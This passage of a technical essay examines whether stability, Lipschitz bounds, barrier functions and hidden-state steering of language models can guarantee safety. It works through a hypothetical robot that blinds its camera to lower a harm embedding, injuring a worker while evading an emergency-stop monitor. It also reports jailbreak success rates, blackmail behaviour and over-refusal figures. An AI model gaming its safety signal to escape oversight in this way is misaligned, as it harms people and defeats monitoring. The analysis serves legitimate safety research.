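after 50 steps. The driver's internal state can be perfectly bounded the whole time, and the steering can respond smoothly to it. A Lipschitz bound on the policy limits the difference at the moment of action, but what happens afterwards depends on the environment.

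The state can grow without bound even if the environment is stable by itself. Under the rule x → 0.5x + u, the state x halves at every step if the agent does nothing. An agent that chooses u = 0.7x has a modest Lipschitz constant of 0.7, but the combined rule is x → 1.2x. Limiting the size of u would eventually stop this growth. For example, an action of at most 10 cannot hold x above 20. In an environment that follows x → 1.2x + u, such a limit makes things worse, because the agent cannot correct the state once it has grown large enough.

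Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that this can happen to an agent that learns from good examples. They study agents that copy an expert's continuous actions, such as steering angles, without practising in the environment or asking the expert for help. In their construction, the environment is exponentially stable, with or without the expert in control, and the expert is smooth and deterministic. Any imitator that is also smooth and deterministic can still make larger errors in use than on the expert's data, by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task.

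The proof uses two environments that the imitator's training data cannot distinguish. Each has an expert whose actions stabilize that environment but would destabilize the other. Both environments are stable without control, so doing nothing would be safe, but it would imitate the expert poorly. An imitator that copies the expert well enough destabilizes one environment, and small errors compound. In a simulation, applying no control produced larger errors at first but eventually did better than every learned policy.

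Simchowitz and colleagues show that an imitator can avoid exponential growth in its errors if the expert's data cover a wide enough range of situations. Committing to several actions at a time also helped in their simulation. They note that for discrete choices, such as words, errors grow at most polynomially with the length of the task. But if the environment may be unstable, no method that learns only from recorded demonstrations can avoid exponential growth.

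Finally, harm that is small at every step can add up. An agent that does 0.01 units of harm per step has done 10,000 units after a million steps. Suppose the embedding tracks this harm perfectly, following E → 0.9E + h, where h is the harm done at each step. With h = 0.01, E rises to 0.1 and stays there, because each update discards 10% of the previous value. E is therefore the same after a thousand steps as after a million.

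A running total of harm with no decay would grow without limit if the harm continued, and it should. So, unlike the remark about ESAI, I would call boundedness necessary only to prevent numerical overflow.

Discounting hides the same problem in ESAI's alignment objective. The objective adds up the lengths of the embeddings over time but gives later steps less weight. With the suggested discount of 0.99 per step, a length of 1 at every step adds up to 100 over an infinite future, and a step 500 steps from now has less than 1% of the present step's weight.

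### Lowering the number instead of the harm

ESAI rewards agents for keeping ‖E‖ low, which they can do by reducing harm or by avoiding the observations that raise ‖E‖. The reward therefore creates an incentive to make the embedding misleading, which was absent from the constructions so far.

For example, suppose a warehouse robot earns a reward of 5 for taking a shortcut that injures a worker and 1 for taking the safe route. If its camera shows the worker during the shortcut, the embedding rises to 10, and each unit subtracts 1 from the reward. The shortcut then yields 5 − 10 = −5, which is worse than the safe route. But if the robot can turn its camera away for a penalty of 0.5, the embedding stays at 0 and the shortcut yields 4.5. The robot therefore gets the most reward by injuring the worker without looking, and the embedding stays well within its bound.

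This would also defeat a safeguard that Rathva and colleagues suggest for deployed systems, an emergency stop that triggers when ‖E‖ exceeds a threshold. Even without this problem, the stop is useless if developers set the threshold above the theorem's bound. If ‖E‖ can never exceed 6, for example, a stop set at 7 never triggers, whatever the robot does.

### The missing link

For a bound on the embedding to limit harm, we need an inequality that connects the two. The simplest version is

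$$\text{harm} \le a\,\|E\| + b,$$

with known numbers a and b, for every situation in which the system will operate. If a = 2, b = 0.1 and ‖E‖ is at most 6, harm is at most 12.1. Whether 12.1 is acceptable is a separate question.

Changing the units of E changes the bound on E but not the limit this inequality places on harm. Dividing E by 100 raises a from 2 to 200, and the limit is still 12.1. An embedding that is always zero doesn't lower the limit either, because b must then be at least as large as the worst harm the system can do. To account for amplification and accumulation, "harm" has to mean the total harm an action causes, including later harm. If the inequality limited only the harm per step, it would allow up to 12,100 units over 1,000 steps.

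A safety filter can fail when its internal representation doesn't track the harm it is meant to prevent. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), a robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate, and a safety filter was supposed to lift the pan before the wax passed 72°C. The filter relied on an internal state learned from camera images. With an ordinary colour camera, it failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials. With an added infrared camera, it succeeded every time.

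The colour images contained too little information about temperature. Kim and colleagues estimated that the encoded colour images reduced uncertainty about whether the wax was too hot by 22%, and the encoded infrared images by 80%. The difference in ordinary accuracy was much smaller, with 87% for colour and 97% for infrared. When they weighted safe and unsafe cases equally, the colour images scored only 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. A developer who looked only at the 87% might have considered the internal state good enough.

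In a second task, the robot tilted an opaque bottle that might contain rice. The colour-only system predicted a spill probability below 20% for more than half of the action sequences that caused a spill. Kim and colleagues then used the predictions for 50 recorded spills to choose an alarm threshold that would miss about 12% of spills. That threshold was a predicted probability of 2%. In 50 new trials with a full bottle, the robot spilled rice in 14%, close to the 12% target.

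This procedure, called conformal calibration, gives something like the missing inequality, with a known error rate. But the calibrated colour-only system refused to pour in 82% of trials with an empty bottle, when pouring was harmless. A system with a touch sensor had the same 14% spill rate and refused in only 40% of such trials. Calibration can compensate for a poor estimate of harm by making the system more cautious, and a better estimate requires less caution.

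The error rate holds only if new situations resemble those used for calibration. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) warns that filters of this type can overestimate safety in unfamiliar situations and so fail to prevent even known kinds of failure. An agent that learns to lower ‖E‖ looks for such situations. The warehouse robot might satisfy the inequality in every test, then discover the trick with the camera and violate the inequality every day afterwards.

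### Testing the link by intervention

A correlation between the embedding and harm is weak evidence of a causal link, because both might depend on something else. If most injuries in a warehouse happen at night, an embedding that tracks darkness will correlate with harm. Intervention tests deliberately change one thing and measure the effect.

Testers can check whether harm affects the embedding by changing the harm and keeping everything else as similar as possible. They might place a crash-test dummy in the robot's path by day and by night, with the camera pointed toward it and away from it. If the embedding stays low whenever the camera points away, the inequality fails in those cases. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) used a similar method on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They changed the dose in a message about taking a painkiller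 and kept the rest nearly constant. The activity of internal vectors for emotion concepts differed between safe and dangerous doses, which suggests that the vectors respond to the meaning of the number.

Whether the embedding affects behaviour needs a separate test. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models can recognize content as harmful while generating it, so an accurate internal signal does not necessarily prevent harmful output. Rathva and colleagues list changing E by hand and observing the agent's behaviour among their open questions. In a trained ESAI agent, the penalty no longer operates, and the embedding affects the agent's actions only through the attention weights. If fixing E at zero leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged, the embedding does not keep the agent safe.

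Sofroniew and colleagues also ran this kind of test. They measured how strongly Claude preferred each of 64 activities, using Elo scores, the rating system from chess. Activity along the "blissful" vector correlated with preference at 0.71, and activity along the "hostile" vector at −0.74. They then added a vector to the model's hidden state while it read half of the activities. Adding "blissful" raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. Across 35 vectors, a vector's original correlation with preference correlated at 0.85 with the effect of adding it. Adding vectors also affected misaligned behaviour, including blackmail.

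For a harm embedding, testers could run the corresponding experiment by raising and lowering E in many situations and measuring the resulting harm. A successful result would show that the embedding can restrain the agent, but testers would still have to estimate a and b from measured harm, then check the inequality on new cases. If 299 independent trials produce no violation, they can be 95% confident that violations occur in fewer than 1% of similar cases. An agent that makes 10,000 decisions a day could still violate the inequality almost 100 times a day. Testers would also have to repeat the trials after any further training against ‖E‖.

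## What must be added to stability to prove safety?

Trials like these can't rule out violations, but control engineers can sometimes prove that none will occur, at least for machines whose motion they can model. They prove stability and safety separately, because a system can have either one without the other.

### Stable but unsafe, safe but not stable

The position x of a weight on a spring with some friction might obey

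$$x'' + 0.4x' + x = 0,$$

where x′ is the velocity and x″ the acceleration. The equilibrium at 0 is exponentially stable, so the weight always ends up at rest there. On the way, however, it overshoots. Released from rest at 1, it swings to about −0.53, back to 0.28, and then to −0.15. If there is a wall at −0.4, the weight hits it on the first swing. The stability proof correctly gives the weight's final position, but the collision happens before the weight gets there.

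Conversely, a vehicle that never leaves its permitted area is safe, even if it never settles anywhere and two copies that start close together drift far apart.

*Neural Certificates for Safe Control Policies* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2020) makes this distinction explicit, noting that many methods for safe learning require the system to converge to a point, which is usually stricter than safety requires. *The Lyapunov Neural Network* (Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2018) instead calls a set of states safe if a system that starts there stays there and converges to a fixed point. By that definition, the weight is safe from every starting position, with or without the wall, and the wandering vehicle is unsafe. The definition makes sense for a robot that explores and must be able to return to a known state, but it rules out collisions only if the set contains no forbidden states.

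### The barrier condition

To prove safety, engineers look for a barrier function h, which is non-negative on a chosen safe set and negative outside it. Every unsafe state must lie outside. If ḣ is the rate at which h changes as the system moves, the barrier condition is

$$\dot h \ge -a\,h$$

for some constant a > 0. Deep inside the safe set, where h is large, h may fall quickly. Near the edge it may fall only slowly, and at the edge, where h = 0, it may not fall at all.

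To see why this gives forward invariance, multiply h by e^(at). The product changes at the rate e^(at)(ḣ + ah), which the condition keeps from being negative. So the product never drops below its starting value h(0), which means that

$$h(t) \ge h(0)\,e^{-at}.$$

If h starts at or above zero, it stays there, and the system never leaves the safe set. The argument doesn't require the system to converge.

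For the weight on the spring, we can try h = 0.16 − x² − v², where v is the velocity. Substituting the equation of motion gives ḣ = 0.8v², so h never falls. A weight released from rest at 0.3 starts with h = 0.07, so it never gets past −0.4. A weight released from rest at 0.75 swings only to −0.395 and just misses the wall, but it starts with h = −0.40, so this barrier can't show that it is safe. In their review *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) note that barrier functions generally certify only some of the truly safe states.

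Engineers can usually influence the motion through a control input u, such as a steering angle or a motor command. A control barrier function is an h for which, at every relevant state, at least one available input satisfies the condition. Given such an h, a safety filter can check each proposed input and replace any that violates the condition with the closest input that satisfies it.

For example, suppose a vehicle is at position p on a 10-metre track, and the input u is its velocity. For the far end of the track, take h = 10 − p. Then ḣ = −u, and the condition becomes u ≤ a(10 − p). With a = 0.5, the vehicle may approach the end at up to 1 metre per second from 2 metres away, but only at up to 0.1 metres per second from 20 centimetres away. A similar rule protects the other end. Any controller, even an untrustworthy neural network, can choose the velocity freely within these limits.

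### What engineers have to know

A barrier proof depends on a correct description of the unsafe set. A few coordinates can describe a wall, but harmful text is much harder to describe. The system also needs sensors that show whether it is near the unsafe set, and the colour camera above the pan of wax did not show this.

Engineers must also know that the controls are strong enough. Suppose a car is 30 metres from a wall, travels at 20 metres per second, and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 40 metres to stop, so it will crash whatever the driver does, even though it hasn't touched anything yet. If h were simply the distance to the wall, it would be positive right up to the impact. A better choice subtracts the stopping distance:

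$$h = \text{distance} - \frac{v^2}{10}.$$

Under full braking, both terms shrink at the same rate, so h stays constant. As long as h is non-negative, the driver can therefore satisfy the condition by braking fully. At 30 metres h is −10, which correctly marks the car as unsafe.

This barrier assumes a dry road. If the road is wet and the brakes are half as strong, a car that starts to brake at h = 0 still hits the wall at about 14 metres per second. So the proof also needs an accurate model of the dynamics. *Neural Barriers* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, 2026) notes that a payload or wind can change a drone's behaviour enough to make it unsafe. The paper's controller learns the change during flight and acts more cautiously when its estimate is uncertain. The resulting guarantee holds with a stated probability and under assumptions about how smoothly the dynamics vary.

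Leaving one variable out of the barrier can cause crashes even if the model is otherwise good. *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure* (Bhave and Khound, 2026) trained two barriers for a simulated aircraft that moves in a vertical plane, one with the direction of the obstacle as an input and one without it. Direction matters because an aircraft climbing toward an obstacle can brake only by cutting thrust and letting gravity slow it, whereas a descending aircraft can use its engine. The paper tested both barriers on 65 starts in which the aircraft was below an obstacle and moving fast, but could have avoided a crash by braking alone. The aircraft crashed in 16 of them when the barrier lacked the direction and in 5 when the barrier included it.

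Finally, the proof needs a bound on disturbances. If wind can push the vehicle on the track forward at 0.2 metres per second, the filter above no longer works, because it allows u = 0 at the end of the track and the wind can then carry the vehicle up to 0.4 metres beyond that point. Requiring u ≤ 0.5(10 − p) − 0.2 keeps the vehicle on the track, provided that it can reverse at 0.2 metres per second. But if the wind reaches 0.5 metres per second, the vehicle can still overshoot by 0.6 metres.

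*Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) addresses what happens after such a surprise. At every step, a predictive safety filter computes a backup plan that leads to a known safe set. An unexpected push can move the system to a state from which no such plan exists, and the filter then can't produce any input. Wabersich and Zeilinger allow temporary constraint violations at a penalty, which they design so that the set of states with a valid backup plan becomes asymptotically stable. A system knocked out of this set, but not too far, then returns to it. Stability improves safety here because the engineers have stabilized a set they already know to be safe.

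### When stability and safety conflict

Most robots need to reach a goal as well as avoid obstacles. For the goal, engineers use a control Lyapunov function V, which is 0 at the goal and positive elsewhere, and which some input can always reduce. A common controller computes the smallest input that reduces V fast enough while satisfying the barrier condition. Sometimes no such input exists. If a robot on a line has to get from 10 to 0 but may not enter the stretch between 4 and 5, it can get no closer than 5. Engineers then typically keep the barrier condition strict and let V fall more slowly or not at all, with a penalty on the shortfall.

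The robot stays safe under this compromise but may never arrive, even when a path exists. In *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020), Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada simulated a robot in a plane with its goal at (0, 0) and a round obstacle of radius 1.5 centred at (0, 3). The Lyapunov function was

$$V = 3x_1^2 + 0.5x_2^2.$$

Some robots that started above the obstacle got stuck on top of it, at (0, 4.5). V is about 10.1 there, and moving 30 degrees around the edge in either direction would raise V to about 10.9, because V penalizes sideways movement more heavily than vertical movement. The controller therefore holds the robot where it is. This false resting point is asymptotically stable, and it attracted even a robot that started at (4, 4), well away from the obstacle.

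Reis and colleagues fix this by rotating V as the robot approaches the obstacle, so that sliding around the edge lowers V. They prove that, for a class of systems with convex barrier functions, no resting points remain on the edge. For quadratic functions and certain linear systems, *On the Stability of Undesirable Equilibria in the Quadratic Program Framework* (2024) derives exact conditions under which the controller adds no stable resting points besides the goal. *Hybrid Lyapunov and Barrier Function-Based Control with Stabilization Guarantees* (2025) describes another remedy, which gives the controller a discrete memory so that it can commit to a choice, such as passing on the left, instead of stopping where left and right look equally good.

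*A Converse Control Lyapunov Theorem for Joint Safety and Stability* (Quartz, Fitzsimmons and Liu, 2025) shows when a conflict is unavoidable. It calls V and h strictly compatible if, at every point on the edge of the safe set, a single input can make V fall and h rise. Under some technical conditions, such a pair exists exactly when a single function W can prove both stability and safety. W must be below 1 inside the safe set and equal to 1 on its edge, and at every point except the goal, some input must make it fall. A controller that keeps reducing W brings the system to the goal and keeps it in the safe set, because leaving would require W to rise. If no such W exists, every choice of V and h conflicts somewhere.

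This theorem allows arbitrarily large inputs, which real motors can't deliver. *Formal Verification of Control Lyapunov-Barrier Functions for Safe Stabilization with Bounded Controls* (Liu, 2025) gives sufficient conditions for compatibility when the inputs are limited. A computer can formally check these conditions.

### A tube around a safe plan

Contraction can help prove safety if something else provides an acceptable path. Suppose a planner has found a path that avoids all obstacles, and a feedback controller steers a robot along it. Under this controller, the robot's motion contracts at rate c in ordinary distance, and disturbances push the robot off course at a speed of at most d. The disturbance bound for contracting systems then implies that a robot starting on the planned path stays within d/c of it, in a tube around the path.

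If the plan keeps a clearance greater than d/c from every obstacle, the robot can't hit one. Its distance from the nearest obstacle is at least the clearance minus d/c, which is positive.

For example, take a drone small enough to treat as a point, with c = 2 per second and gusts that push it at up to 60 centimetres per second. The tube has a radius of 30 centimetres, so a plan with 50 centimetres of clearance is safe. A flight through the middle of a window 50 centimetres wide has 25 centimetres of clearance, so the proof fails, although the drone might well get through. A controller with c = 4 would reduce the radius to 15 centimetres, and the tube would then fit through the window, if the motors can respond that fast.

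The tube keeps the drone safe only if the map and the plan are right. If the map omits a wall, the drone can follow the plan perfectly and still hit the wall. The other assumptions affect the tube's width. A drone that starts off the path needs a wider tube at first. If the contraction proof uses a weighted distance, converting it to metres might triple the radius, from 0.3 to 0.9 metres.

*Tube-Certified Trajectory Tracking for Nonlinear Systems With Robust Control Contraction Metrics* (Zhao, Lakshmanan and colleagues, 2021) precomputes tubes that are valid for any planned path, so a planner can treat the tube's width as a fixed constraint. The paper designs the controller to make the tube narrow and proves that, under mild assumptions, it is narrower than the tube from an earlier contraction method.

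Such a guarantee is usable only if the tube is narrow enough for the available space. *Learning Tube-Certified Control using Robust Contraction Metrics* (2023) uses a simulated aircraft in a confined space to compare two methods that learn the metric and the controller with neural networks. The older method's tube was so wide that the planner found no route to the goal, but the new method's tube left room for one. However, training only penalizes violations of the contraction condition, so the networks may not satisfy it at every state.

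If the learned controller approximates one known to contract, engineers can count its error as another disturbance. *Learning-based Robust Motion Planning with Guaranteed Stability* (2021) uses this idea to bound the distance between the target path and the actual one. In the drone example, a learning error equivalent to a disturbance of up to 0.2 metres per second would widen the tube from 0.3 to 0.4 metres. The calculation requires a proven limit on the learning error wherever the drone might go, which a low average error on test data does not provide.

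### Extending tests to the points between them

A Lipschitz bound can turn a finite number of tests into a statement about a whole region. Suppose a harm score has a Lipschitz constant of at most L and any score above T is unacceptable. Testers choose points so that every state in the region is within distance r of one of them. If every tested score is at most T − Lr, no state in the region has a score above T, because moving from a tested point to any state within r raises the score by at most Lr. With L = 2, r = 0.1 and T = 1, the tested scores must be at most 0.8.

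Richards and colleagues use the same argument to verify a Lyapunov function. Its value must fall at every state in a region, so they check a finite set of points and require it to fall by an extra margin at each one. The margin is a Lipschitz constant multiplied by a measure of how far apart the points are.

The number of tests is the main obstacle. To cover a cube with sides of length 1 at r = 0.1, we can divide it into small cubes and test the centre of each. The corners of a small cube are farthest from its centre, so in n dimensions its side can be at most 0.2/√n. In two dimensions, this means 8 cubes per side and 64 tests. In three dimensions, it means 9 per side and 729 tests. In 32 dimensions, the suggested size of an ESAI embedding, it means 29 per side and

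$$29^{32} \approx 10^{47}$$

tests. A cleverer arrangement can't rescue the method. A ball of radius 0.1 in 32 dimensions fills only about 4 × 10⁻³⁸ of the cube, so any arrangement needs at least 2 × 10³⁷ tests. A computer that had run a billion tests per second since the Big Bang would have completed about 4 × 10²⁶.

Making the score less sensitive helps, but not enough. Halving L allows r to double to 0.2 with the same margin, but the grid still needs about 4 × 10³⁷ points. L must also apply to the actual harm, not just to a classifier's harm score.

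*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) measures this problem on population models. A Lipschitz-based method needed a million samples to certify a two-dimensional model. In three dimensions, it used 64 million samples and still had not succeeded after 12 hours. The paper's own method needed 9 samples in two dimensions, 10 in three dimensions and 107 in 100 dimensions.

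It avoids the explosion by using monotonicity instead of a Lipschitz bound. A system is monotone if raising any part of its state or input never lowers any part of the next state. The method also requires that raising any part of an unsafe state leaves it unsafe. Suppose the states are drug concentrations and high concentrations are toxic. If a patient who starts with the highest concentration of every drug and receives the highest doses stays below the toxic level, so does every patient with lower values. One test at the top corner of a box therefore covers the entire box, however large.

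With this method, Alavi and colleagues certified a simulated traffic network with 1,000 states and an oscillator network with 13,659 states, based on a power grid. Certifying the oscillator network took 13,666 samples and about 13 minutes. The proof assumes that the system is known to be monotone and that the simulator is accurate. The number of samples grows only linearly with the dimension, provided the number of boxes doesn't grow with it. The search can also end without finding a certificate. Many kinds of harm don't increase in only one direction. Too much insulin is dangerous, but so is too little, so a test at the highest dose doesn't show whether the lowest is safe.

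### Learned barriers on robots

Engineers have applied control barrier functions to cruise control, drones and walking robots, according to *Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning* (2026). When researchers cannot write a suitable function by hand, they train a neural network to act as one. Training usually penalizes violations of the barrier condition at sampled states, so a low training loss does not prove that the condition holds everywhere.

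The loss can even miss violations at the sampled states. The barrier of Jin and colleagues, which has the opposite sign to h, must be at or below zero at every starting state. Their practical loss penalizes the barrier only when its average over the sampled starting states is positive. If the barrier is −1 at half of those states and 0.5 at the other half, the average is −0.25 and this part of the loss is zero, although half the samples violate the condition. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that minimizing the sampled loss may not produce a valid certificate.

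Bhave and Khound give unusually detailed results for a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four rotors and a 12-dimensional state. They trained one barrier relative to a single obstacle and reused it, without retraining, for every obstacle on new maps. The controller also simulated each proposed input before using it. A one-step check covered only the next time step, and a backup check also simulated braking afterwards. If no proposed input passed, the drone braked. The table shows the results when the drone started from rest.

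| Controller | Runs | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Learned barrier with either check | 576 per check | 0 |
| Learned barrier without a check | 576 | 5 |
| Backup check without a barrier | 288 | 10 |
| One-step check without a barrier | 288 | 23 |

The barrier and the check both contributed, but nobody has proved that the check works, and the evidence for the barrier was only statistical. The barrier satisfied the required condition at 99.9% or more of the sampled states near the edge of its safe set, and at 99.1% of those where the drone was not rotating. The theory also assumes continuous control, whereas the controller updated its input 20 times per second. As a result, even in runs without a collision, the drone sometimes went up to 25 centimetres into the 40-centimetre safety margin around an obstacle.

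A harder test started the drone close to an obstacle and moving toward it. Of 288 such starts, 48 were inside the learned safe set, and none of these led to a collision. The drone crashed in more than 180 of the others, but braking could not have prevented any of those crashes. The learned set was cautious, since it included only 47% of the starts from which braking would have worked. At one setting, a hand-designed barrier was just as safe in these tests, but its safe set included fewer of the fast starts. At settings that included more of them, 19% to 36% of the included starts ended in a collision.

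### Limits of current methods

Schoellig and colleagues describe a trade-off among methods for finding safe sets. Reachability analysis works backwards from the forbidden states and approximates the largest possible safe set, but the computation it requires grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 grid points per variable, three variables require a million points and the quadrotor's twelve require 10²⁴. Wabersich and Zeilinger put the practical limit for such explicit calculations at three or four dimensions. Barrier functions take less computation to obtain, but they are difficult to construct for nonlinear systems in general. Predictive filters avoid computing a large safe set in advance, but they must solve a planning problem at every step.

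The guarantees also depend on the learning method. For reinforcement learning without a model of the dynamics, the review lists the guarantees as "none intrinsic", but an external safety filter can add one. In an example with a cart balancing a pole, a barrier-based filter kept the cart within its permitted range throughout training, and the agent learned from fewer interactions than without the filter. A popular alternative is to limit the expected total cost of violations. This is a weaker requirement, since the average can be low even if disasters occasionally happen.

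In some areas, few of these methods have been used on hardware. For example, neural networks can imitate a slow but reliable planner and run much faster. Researchers have done considerable theoretical work on keeping these networks within their constraints, but Schoellig and colleagues found only a few hardware applications, in fields such as power electronics, robotics and car control units. They also call for benchmarks that measure safety and robustness alongside performance. Of the 182 papers in the conference series they reviewed, 38 released their code.

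Another open problem is how to preserve guarantees while a system keeps learning after deployment. A safety filter makes part of this easier, because engineers can retrain the policy behind it without redoing the proof. But if they retrain the barrier or the dynamics model, they have to verify the new version before relying on it.

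## Do safety constraints on a language model's hidden states guarantee safe text?

Nobody can write down a boundary for harmful text the way engineers can describe the edge of a vehicle's track. Several research groups therefore learn a boundary from examples and steer a language model's hidden states to the safe side of it. Some of these methods come with a theorem about the hidden states, but whether the text is safe also depends on where the learned boundary lies.

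### A path through hidden states

A language model writes one token at a time. Before each token, it processes the prompt and everything it has written so far, which produces a hidden state at every layer. If we record the hidden state at one layer after each token, we get a sequence of points. *Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) treats this sequence as the path of a moving object, which lets it apply barrier functions.

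The method learns a safe region from a model's responses to harmful requests, which a classifier labels safe or unsafe. Each hidden state produced during a response gets the label of the whole response. Nine kinds of attack on 320 harmful behaviours gave about 2.75 million labelled states per model. The method then trains a function to be non-negative on the states labelled safe and negative on those labelled unsafe.

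These labels are rough because, if a model opens with "Chemistry is a fascinating subject" and then explains how to make a bomb, the states behind the opening words count as unsafe too. Tran and colleagues argue that this is reasonable because a hidden state also carries information about the request. But the function learns which states are typical of responses the classifier rejected, which isn't quite the same as learning what is harmful.

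### A region with flat sides

An earlier method, SaP (Safety Polytope), uses a region with flat sides. In *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, Chen, As and Krause (2025) define each side by a linear inequality, and a state counts as safe if it satisfies all the inequalities. In two dimensions, these might be x ≤ 3, y ≤ 2 and x + y ≤ 4. The point (3, 2) satisfies the first two but violates the third, so it counts as unsafe.

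SaP adds a layer that turns the hidden state into a list of features, most of them zero, and applies the inequalities to those features. This layer helps different facets respond to different kinds of harm. Although the training labels were only "safe" and "unsafe", one facet came to respond mainly to bullying and another mainly to sexual content.

When a state falls outside the region while the model is writing, SaP searches for the nearest state inside and continues from there. From (3, 2), it could move to (2.5, 1.5). SaP takes only a few steps of an approximate search, so the new state may still violate some of the inequalities that an exact solution would satisfy. Chen, As and Krause prove nothing about where the steered states end up and leave formal guarantees to future work.

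The evidence for SaP is therefore experimental, and comes from tests against attacks that disguise or reword harmful requests to get a model to comply. SaP reduced the average success rate of nine attack methods from 12.9% to 0.3% on Llama2-7B, from 55.8% to 3.3% on Ministral-8B, and from 27.6% to 11.8% on Qwen2-1.5B. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, hardly changed.

However, SaP sometimes made the models, especially Ministral-8B, write incoherent text under attack. Gibberish counts as a failed attack, so part of the improvement may come from incoherent responses rather than safe ones. MMLU doesn't measure this because its questions are not attacks.

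The region classified 84% to 91% of test cases correctly, depending on the model. An ordinary neural network with the same number of parameters did better, at 88% to 97%, but steering with it gave a weaker defence. This is possibly because steering moves states to places with few training examples, where a boundary that separates the recorded examples well can still be wrong.

### Curved boundaries and a local proof

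Tran and colleagues replace the flat facets with four small neural networks, each of which acts as a barrier function b. Their method, BarrierSteer, treats the change in the hidden state h from one token to the next as a step u. If the new state is on the unsafe side, BarrierSteer replaces the step with the closest one that satisfies

$$\nabla b(h)\cdot u + \alpha\,b(h) \ge 0.$$

The first term is the predicted change in b, so this is the barrier condition from robotics. The constant α sets the steering strength. If b is −2 and α is 0.01, the predicted increase in b must be at least 0.02.

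To enforce K barriers at once, BarrierSteer combines them into a single function,

$$B = -\frac{1}{\kappa}\ln\left(e^{-\kappa b_1} + \dots + e^{-\kappa b_K}\right),$$

which is never larger than the smallest of them. If B is non-negative, so is every barrier. A formula then gives the corrected step directly, which takes 2.4 milliseconds per token, compared with 191 for SaP's search.

The theorem guarantees that steering keeps a state inside the combined region if it is already there. If the state is outside, the violation shrinks to at most e^(−α) times its previous size with each token. With α = 0.01, the value in the main tests, the guaranteed reduction is only about 1% per token. A violation could therefore take 70 tokens to halve, and by then the model may have written a paragraph of harmful instructions.

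Both parts require that the barriers be smooth, which the design ensures, and that the hidden state change over one step roughly as the simple model predicts. The second condition is an approximation, because the next hidden state depends on which token the model picks and can jump. Tran and colleagues therefore describe the result as local. They say that BarrierSteer does not offer a worst-case safety guarantee, because the training data are finite and a state inside the learned region can still lead to harmful text.

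The BarrierSteer paper measures the effect on text with 80 harmful behaviours not used in training. Each cell in the table gives the rate without and then with BarrierSteer. "Adaptive attack" is a stronger attack that adjusts to the defended model. "Harmless requests refused" is measured on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

| Model | Ordinary attacks succeed | Adaptive attack succeeds | Harmless requests refused |
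|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% → 0.0% | 70% → 53% | 28.0% → 32.0% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% → 0.8% | 74% → 20% | 20.4% → 21.0% |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1% → 1.3% | 72% → 2% | 41.6% → 43.4% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% → 0.7% | 62% → 25% | 27.6% → 29.4% |

MMLU accuracy fell by 1.7 points on Ministral-8B and barely changed on the other models. The only large loss was on a set of math word problems, where Qwen2-1.5B's score dropped from 24.9% to 13.0%. Three other steering methods, including SaP, produced almost the same drop, so the cause may be something all four methods share rather than the barriers.

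Stronger steering gives more protection but makes the model less useful. On Qwen2-1.5B, raising α from 0.01 to 1 cut the adaptive attack's success rate from 25% to 3%. It also raised refusals of harmless requests from 29% to 77% and lowered MMLU accuracy from 56% to 38%.

A small κ can also make the combined barrier B much stricter than the individual barriers. If all K barriers have the same value b, then B equals b − (ln K)/κ. With four barriers and κ = 100, as in the main tests, B is only 0.014 below b. But Tran and colleagues also trained a separate barrier for each of 14 kinds of harm and combined them with κ = 0.01, which puts B 264 below b. The combined region then contains only states where the barriers average at least 264, although training only pushes safe states to 0 or above. BarrierSteer therefore pushes states far beyond the boundary that the labels support.

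This reduced harmful responses from 22.8% to 0.9%, compared with 7.6% for κ = 50. But Tran and colleagues report only the rate of harmful responses for this test, so we can't tell how useful the model still was. In a separate test on Gemma-2-9B, lowering κ from 100 to 1 cut MMLU accuracy from 71% to 44%.

### Another meaning of "stable"

In *Toward Stable Value Alignment*, Chen and colleagues, a different group from the one behind SaP, try to move values out of the language model's changeable hidden states and into a separate module. They leave the model's weights unchanged.

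The module takes the hidden states at one layer and compresses them into a vector of 128 or 256 numbers. One part of the module encodes the text by itself and another relates it to the prompt, since whether a sentence is harmful can depend on the conversation. A discriminator then uses the vector to compute a risk score and the direction in which the score falls fastest. The module converts this direction into 5 to 10 "bridge tokens", artificial vectors that it inserts after the prompt. Later layers attend to these as they do to ordinary words. Every five tokens, the module updates the bridge tokens by mixing 80% of the old vectors with 20% of new ones.

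This smooth updating resembles a contracting system, but Chen and colleagues use "stability" in a different sense, to mean that harmful and harmless cases remain separable across contexts. They measure separability by the probability that a random harmful case gets a higher risk score than a random harmless one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

Separability is independent of contraction and Lipschitz bounds. If every harmless case scores between 0 and 1 and every harmful case scores between 1.001 and 100, separability is perfect, even if a tiny change to the input can move a case from one group to the other. A score that never changes has a Lipschitz constant of 0 but a separability of only 0.5. The paper proves no theorem about the path of the hidden states or the value vector, so its case for stability is entirely empirical.

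Separability was 0.963 on new examples from the training sources but fell to 0.794 on ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations not used in the module's training. A random harmless case outscored a random harmful one about 21% of the time on ToxicChat, up from 4%. Accuracy did not reflect the drop in separability, since it only went from 89.6% to 89.5%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the drop and claim only that the main distinction survives. Two simpler classifiers trained on the same data reached a separability of only 0.554 and 0.575 on ToxicChat, so the module's structure does seem to help.

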